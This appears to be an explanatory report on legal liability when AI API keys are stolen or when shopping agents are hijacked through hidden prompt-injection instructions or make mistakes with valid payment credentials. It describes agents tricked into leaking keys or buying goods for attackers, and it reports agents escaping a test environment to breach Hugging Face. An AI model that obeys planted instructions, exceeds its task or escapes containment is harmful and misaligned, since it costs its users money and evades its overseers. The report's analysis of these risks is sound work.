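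Britain had also started publishing how well the largest banks prevented scams and refunded victims. Firms used the tables to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier Economics found little sign that publication changed their spending on prevention, and no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. This weakens the case for requiring AI providers only to publish their theft and refund figures.

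### How AI providers would probably respond

**Acting on warnings.** A provider that had to pay would most likely stop more of the thefts it already notices. In the Reddit complaint about a bill that grew to $18,596 after Google had sent a warning, Google could have paused the key without any new technology. British firms most often responded to their rule by improving their monitoring, although theft is harder for them to detect because the real customer asks them to send the money.

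How much more a provider would do is uncertain, because the change in its incentives depends on how many stolen charges it collects now, and no provider publishes that figure. The British firms that reported the biggest changes were generally those that had refunded the least. A legal duty would add little to what theft costs Google if it already waives most of these bills after a complaint, but would matter a great deal if it usually collects.

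If providers had to pay for thefts, they would almost certainly set tighter default limits. Some limits would probably be too tight, because a provider that pays for thefts but not for outages has little reason to avoid stopping an honest customer's job. The British rule creates a similar incentive, and the evaluation found that some payments had become slower or more awkward, mainly ones that looked risky. It found no clear evidence that people used Faster Payments less.

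Firms in Britain warned that the rule might lead them to drop riskier customers or might keep new companies out of the market. The evaluation found no clear evidence of either after a year, but a year is too short to rule them out. AI providers would have less reason than those firms to turn small customers away, because low spending limits would contain the risk.

Small businesses that resell AI models would probably have more trouble. One British firm's refund costs rose by 2.6% of its revenue, while most firms' costs fell or rose by less than 0.5%. One large theft could cost a reseller a far larger share of its revenue. These predictions are guesses by analogy, since no AI provider has faced such a rule.

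**Identity checks.** Identity checks at account opening don't stop a thief who uses another customer's key, so liability for stolen usage gives providers only a weak reason to add them. The checks would help against people who open an account, sell the access and then report a theft. In Britain, the extra inconvenience came mainly from monitoring and interrupted payments rather than from opening accounts. Providers may still add identity checks for a separate reason, to prevent misuse of their models.

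None of the four cases includes data on what customers ended up paying, so any figure for a price increase would be invented. Britain's experience suggests that total refunds needn't grow if prevention improves, but prevention and claims handling also cost money.

**Thieves moving elsewhere.** In several of these cases fraud moved elsewhere, and it would probably do so here. If a cap covered only AI models, an intruder who had taken over a cloud account could rent ordinary servers and mine cryptocurrency instead. A cap on everything billed to the account would prevent that. Thieves could also turn to providers in countries without a cap. The protected customers would still benefit, but total theft would fall by less than one country's figures suggested.

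The design of the rule may matter as much as who pays. The chip-card shift rewarded companies for having a particular technology, so they installed it, and thieves exploited the magnetic stripe that remained on the card. The British reimbursement rule made firms pay for most eligible losses regardless of their technology, and the firms chose a mixture of measures. British banks in the 1990s bought security hardware largely for use in disputes.

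Under a conduct rule, an AI provider might similarly add a spending limit, leave it off by default, and cite it whenever a customer complained, unless the rule required the limit to be on from the start. A provider that had to cover the loss itself would gain nothing from a control that nobody used.

### What Google did without a legal duty

Google and OpenAI both strengthened their spending controls in 2026, although no law made them pay for stolen usage. Providers can therefore improve security without being legally liable. Both companies faced other pressure. Customers with runaway agents wanted spending caps, journalists were writing about enormous bills, and Truffle Security had embarrassed Google over the Maps keys.

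Google loses little money when its controls fail, because customers pay for usage that runs past a cap or continues after an alert. If Google had had to pay for that usage, it would probably have looked sooner at the delay before its caps take effect and at the automatic upgrades that raise an account's limit.

The design of Google's billing system and some customers' dislike of strict limits may also explain these weaknesses, though Google was willing to inconvenience customers when it rejected their unrestricted keys. Its record in 2026 is good evidence that competition and bad publicity can lead a provider to build tools. It is weaker evidence about whether they lead providers to turn those tools on by default, because little time has passed and Google may yet turn on more of them.

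A provider could measure at modest cost how a cap on losses affects customers' carelessness, which none of the four cases measures well. It could promise a randomly chosen half of its new small accounts that they would owe no more than $50 for stolen usage, then compare how often keys leaked and how quickly customers reported thefts in the two groups. This wouldn't show how a provider behaves when it is required to pay. The best evidence for that would come from one country or state adopting a cap before its neighbors, as long as providers published the same theft figures for the places with and without the cap.

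## When a valid credential is used by a hijacked or mistaken agent

Under most of the older rules on stolen credentials, the first question is whether the account holder authorized the use. That is easy to answer when a thief copies a key, but much harder when the holder gave the credential to an AI agent that then did something the holder didn't want, either because an attacker steered it with hidden instructions or because it misread its task.

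In the METR theft, the attacker got an agent to hand over its API key. If the attacker had instead told METR's agents to do the work for them, the bill could have been just as large, but every request would have come from METR's own software with METR's own key.

### One purchase, three versions

Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent a card and tells it to buy a printer for under $200, but an online shop charges the card $900. If the credential was stolen, a thief copied the card details from the agent's files and ordered a $900 laptop. If the agent was hijacked, it followed hidden instructions on a web page and used the customer's card to order the laptop and ship it to an attacker. If the agent made a mistake, it misunderstood the budget and bought a $900 office printer, which was delivered to the customer.

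If the customer paid by debit card, Regulation E decides what a consumer owes the bank. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or code to don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. A consumer who lends a card to a relative or coworker is therefore "fully liable" if the borrower spends more than they agreed, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*.

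The thief who copied the card details had no authority to use them, and the customer never gave the thief the card. The customer would owe only the small amounts that Regulation E allows when a theft is reported promptly.

The customer would probably owe the full $900 for the printer the agent bought by mistake. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the agent isn't one. If the agent is the customer's tool, the customer made the payment. If the company that runs the agent made the payment, the company is a "person", but the customer gave it the card.

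A hijacked purchase involves an attacker who had no authority and never received the card. If a court decided that the attacker initiated the payment, Regulation E would protect the customer. The bank would argue that the customer's own software sent the payment after someone manipulated it, so the case is closer to one where a customer falls for a scam and sends the money personally. Regulation E generally doesn't protect customers in that situation.

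The CFPB's comments give each side some support. If a robber forces a consumer to withdraw cash, the withdrawal counts as unauthorized, so a consumer can be protected even after operating the machine. But the comment on fraud covers a thief who obtained the card or code by fraud, and this attacker gained the use of the credential without obtaining it. The customer seems to have the better argument, because the exception for lent cards holds people responsible for someone they chose to trust, and the customer didn't choose to trust the attacker.

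Lawyers for the banks differ on how much is at stake. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, argues that the exception may apply to agents, so consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Lande (2026), a lawyer, warned in January that agents could "dramatically increase bank liability" under the same regulation. Both could be right if banks win the cases about mistakes but lose many of those about hijacking.

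A customer who paid by credit card is in a stronger position in the hijacked version. The credit card rule has the same exception for lent cards, but the comment on fraud in CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* is wider than the one for debit cards. It also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery", which is a fairly good description of an attacker who plants hidden instructions.

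The issuer could still argue that the agent had apparent authority, which would put the purchase outside the rule's protection. The CFPB leaves that question to state law. Apparent authority generally exists when the account holder's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that a person may act for the account holder. The 2004 ruling in *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc* (FindLaw) shows how a cardholder can create it by accident. An accounting manager had American Express add her to her employer's account without the employer's knowledge. She charged $133,254.79 for clothing, travel, jewelry and other personal items, and paid the bills with company checks. American Express sent ten monthly statements that listed her as a cardholder.

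The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company gave her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the statements, not by failing to read them. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 1996 that failing to read statements was enough. The Washington court attributed the company's trouble to letting one person both approve and pay the bills.

A customer who lets an agent shop and also pay the card bill would be making the same decision. After months of paid statements, the issuer could reasonably believe that the customer approved the agent's purchases. The court distinguished a cardholder whose bank pays the bill automatically, without the cardholder's notice of the charges. It is unclear whether a customer has notice of the charges on a statement that only the agent has read.

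A shop that planted the hidden text couldn't reasonably believe that the agent was acting for the customer. If an outsider planted the text in a product review on the shop's page, the shop has a better argument, though it controls the page and could have removed the review.

### Whether the customer is bound to the shop

A customer who loses a dispute with the bank may still have a claim against the shop, depending on whether the agent's order created a contract. The law can treat the agent in two ways.

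Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, would treat the AI agent like an employee. The customer would only have to honor purchases that the agent had actual or apparent authority to make. The other approach treats the agent as a tool, so an order it sends is the customer's order. This is harsher on the customer, who is bound even if the purchase went beyond the instructions.

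The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, mostly takes the tool approach. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and allows such programs to form contracts even if no person knew the terms. The drafters expected that programs might one day learn and act more independently, and left courts to adapt the law.

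The act lets people undo some errors. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to correct it, provided they report the error promptly, try to return the goods and haven't benefited from them. But this right covers only a person's own errors. The drafters' comments treat a software error as a system error, governed by any error-checking procedure the two sides agreed on and otherwise by the ordinary law of mistake. That law usually releases a mistaken buyer only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A shop has no reason to question an order for one $900 printer, though it might question an order for a hundred printers going to a small apartment.

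| | Stolen card details | Hijacked agent | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Unauthorized; the customer owes little after a prompt report | Disputed; depends on who "initiated" the payment | The customer probably owes $900 |
| Credit card | Unauthorized; the customer owes at most $50 | Probably unauthorized, unless the agent had apparent authority | The customer probably owes $900 |
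| Contract with the shop | No contract with the customer | Probably binding if the agent is a tool, but not if it needed authority | Binding, unless the shop had reason to know |
| Who has the goods | The thief | The attacker | The customer |

The last row matters in practice. A customer with an unwanted printer can often return it and lose only the shipping cost, regardless of the law of mistake. A customer whose agent sent a laptop to an attacker has nothing to return, so the case where the law is least certain is also one of the most expensive.

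A liability cap on stolen AI usage would create the same uncertainty if it copied the card rule's definition of unauthorized use. The cap would plainly cover the $600,000 of usage that the attacker obtained with METR's key, but it might not cover the same usage if METR's own agents had run it on the attacker's instructions. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by defining unauthorized use to include requests that an outsider caused by planting instructions or breaking into the agent. The planted text would often remain in the agent's logs as evidence, but a dishonest customer could plant such text too, so the provider would need to check its source.

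### What officials and courts had said by late 2026

No American court appears to have decided who pays when an attacker hijacks an agent that holds a valid payment credential. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* reports remarks on June 26, 2026, by Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services. She described the risks as unresolved and acknowledged that payments without a human's active approval are in tension with regulators' traditional expectations. The law firm expects the department to hold the bank, lender or other licensed company responsible, partly because those are the companies it supervises.

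PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that another New York official, a state enforcement attorney, told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The two positions could work together if the bank refunded the customer and then recovered the money from the provider, but the bank would need a contract or a law that let it collect.

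Congress has considered AI agents but has not settled who bears the losses. According to the Bank Policy Institute (2026), Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether the law was ready for a payment that goes wrong "because an agent has done something unauthorized". On July 21, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would give consumers a right to use agents on large online platforms. An earlier draft would have required those agents to follow the user's directions, act with the care of a prudent person, keep real-time records, and get the user's specific consent before passing their authority to anyone else, according to a summary from Warner's office (2026).

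These duties would give a customer a good argument whether the agent was mistaken or hijacked. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs much more than expected. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

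Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill meant to help companies identify the agents on their networks and the people behind them. The bill would help victims find someone to sue, but it wouldn't decide whether that person was liable.

The few relevant cases concern other kinds of harm. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a passenger. By the same reasoning, a customer couldn't blame the agent for a mistaken purchase. That year, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. That ruling offers more help to anyone trying to hold an AI supplier responsible, but it came at an early stage of a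 discrimination case.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that Amazon accuses of hiding its identity, according to National Law Review. The dispute is about whether a shop has to let an agent in, not who pays for what the agent buys.

### How payment schemes record consent and limits

Banks have trouble knowing who is making a payment. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports a warning that the party logging in may be the customer's own agent, and the bank must decide whether to trust it. PYMNTS notes that a bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorized.

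In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the customer's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the agent held a valid access token, a digital pass that the customer may have approved weeks earlier.

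Payment and technology companies have introduced several schemes to close this gap:

- **Google's Agent Payments Protocol.** As Google launched it in September 2025, the customer signs digital documents called mandates. A customer who is present signs the exact shopping cart. One who will be away signs the conditions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry date.
- **Visa's and Mastercard's agent programs.** Both networks announced in April 2025 that they would give agents tokens in place of the real card number. The customer can set limits on what the agent spends.
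- **OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol.** In the version that the two companies published in September 2025, a payment token works for one shop, up to a maximum amount, until a set time.

A token with a $200 maximum would have blocked the $900 charge whether the agent was hijacked or mistaken, and no one would have had to decide who had authority. It would also have limited how much a thief could charge after copying the token instead of the card number.

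Limits offer less protection when the charge stays below them. An attacker who knew that customers often set a $200 limit could steer the agent toward a $190 purchase, and the records would look like those of a genuine one. The conditions a customer signs can also be wrong. Luitel suggests that the agent's company should turn each request into specific limits, such as 15 minutes of searching with no purchase, and have the customer approve them before the agent starts. That would catch many misunderstandings, as long as customers read what they approve. The company would also have strong evidence against a customer who approved the wrong limits.

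Good records don't settle who should pay for a loss. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge. A customer who signed a $200 limit accepted that the agent might spend that much, but may not have agreed to pay for a foolish or manipulated choice.

None of these schemes appears to include a public rule on who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Under the OpenAI and Stripe protocol, the shop remains the seller and handles refunds and disputes. Otherwise the card networks' ordinary rules apply, so who bears the loss depends largely on whether the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity. With an agent, that confirmation may happen when the customer sets up the token, long before the purchase. If a network accepts this earlier confirmation, fraud losses would move from the shop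 to the issuer. The customer would also find it harder to call the purchase unauthorized, because they personally approved the token.

In an interview that the payments consultancy TSG republished, Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, raised the possibility of an agent buying the wrong thing and said, "The rules here are not fully formed yet." The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may start using new payment systems that offer consumers less protection than today's cards.

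### Losses that fall on outsiders

An agent can also harm people who have no account with anyone involved. If the customer in the hijacked version gets a refund, the bank may take the $900 back from the shop, which has already shipped the laptop. The shop can sue the attacker if it can find them. It might also sue the company that runs the agent, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract.

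Suppose instead that an attacker steers a small company's customer-service agent into revealing its customers' private data. The customers would probably sue the company first, because it chose the agent and gave it access to the data. The company could then try to recover its losses from the AI provider, but their contract would probably limit the claim to a year's fees.

Its customers never signed that contract, so the limit probably wouldn't bind them if they sued the provider directly. They would have to prove that the provider was careless and that its carelessness caused the leak. They could therefore have a harder case to prove than the provider's own customer, but they could also recover much more.

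Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that companies can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. After so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a company should expect that kind of harm even if it can't foresee the details, and should limit the agent's powers in advance. They leave open whether the company that uses an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even when it was careful, but warn that this could discourage companies from using agents unless they can manage and insure the risk.

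A victim must first find out whose agent caused the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant copies itself seventeen times and consults another company's model, some small open-source models and a network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. The small models no longer exist, every company denies responsibility, and nobody recognizes the agent that approved the change.

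Arbel and colleagues call the task of tracing an agent's action to a responsible human "thin" identity. They expect people to obstruct this tracing, because anyone who uses agents has a reason to make them hard to trace. Payment credentials make tracing easier, since a card or an API key leads back to an account. But that account may belong to a theft victim, and a chain of agents may include several companies that never saw the original instruction.

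Identification was much easier in July 2026, when a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a testing environment. Davis Wright Tremaine cites METR's finding that about 700 agents carried out the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI's parent foundation, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had built the models and was running them, so nobody had to decide whether the developer or the user was in charge.

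### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Zhang and Xu would let users send agents into their online accounts if the agents met certified standards, including written procedures for dealing with prompt injection. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the task the user had approved, for missing logs, and for ignoring a user who had withdrawn permission. The platform that hosts the account would be responsible for careless login security and for refusing certified agents without good reason. The account holder would be responsible for conduct such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning, and the agent's certifier for grossly negligent reviews.

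Under this division, the agent's provider would pay for both the hijacked laptop and the $900 printer, since neither was within the approved task. The weakness is that the account holder pays only for losses from deliberate or knowing conduct. A customer who wrote "get me a decent printer" and disliked the price wouldn't bear the loss, and neither would one who left a card number in a public file. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a single correct liability rule, so lawmakers could also hold account holders liable for carelessness without contradicting the model.

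Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposes treating the developers and operators of agents as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. This would help a customer whose agent chose a $900 printer because the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation. It would help less after a hijacking, where the fault is usually poor security rather than a conflict of interest. The duty of care in Warner's bill suits hijackings better.

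Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each action would need a digital certificate that belonged to the company, so a victim could trace the action to an owner and collect from the company's assets. They think such a company would also have a reason to behave lawfully, because its agents would need its money to pursue their own goals.

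According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), US law currently can't hold an agent itself responsible, and an agent has nothing of its own to pay with. The new companies would change that, but they wouldn't prevent hijacking. The certificate would be another valid credential, and an attacker could take control of the agent that held it. A company with few assets might also leave its victims with very little.

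### Whether the developer should answer for hijacking

The main argument for making developers pay is that they can do more than customers to prevent hijacking, which works because AI models sometimes can't distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read. A developer can train a model to resist such attacks, scan web pages for them, and make the agent ask before it pays an unfamiliar shop. It also sees attacks on all its customers, while a customer may never have heard of prompt injection and can't see the instructions hidden in a web page. OpenAI tells users in its terms to set limits and review what the agent does, but people use an agent to avoid giving a task that much attention.

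The cost might be small for ordinary shopping. If an agent made a million purchases averaging $60, and attackers hijacked one in 10,000 for $900 each, the losses would total $90,000, or 9 cents per purchase (0.15% of sales). A developer could raise its fees by that much more easily than one customer could absorb $900. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a real hijacking rate.

Developers have some good arguments against bearing these losses. No known method stops every prompt injection, so they would pay for some attacks even after taking every reasonable precaution. The customer often decides what the agent reads and which accounts it can use. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to give agents only the access they need, and a company that ignores this advice can turn a minor attack into a large loss. A developer that sells a $20 subscription can't reasonably insure every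 payment that a business might let the agent make. If it had to, it might require a human to approve each step, which would make the agent much less useful.

The word "developer" can also refer to several companies. One company may train the model, another may build the agent, and the customer may connect the agent to a bank account. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, so the company that trained it may not know that the agent exists.

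Holding developers liable makes the most sense for consumer agents that one company builds, runs and connects to payments. That company can set a spending limit, pause suspicious purchases and keep records, so it could reasonably refund hijacked purchases up to the limit. It shouldn't have to refund every disappointing purchase, because it can't easily tell whether the agent misread an instruction or the customer changed their mind, but it could make returns easy.

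The case for making the model's developer bear the loss is much weaker when a business builds its own agent on someone else's model and lets it move large sums, because the business designed the system and chose its powers, and the developer may see only a stream of text. But the developer should still answer for specific failures, such as advertising a protection that didn't work or hiding a weakness it knew about.
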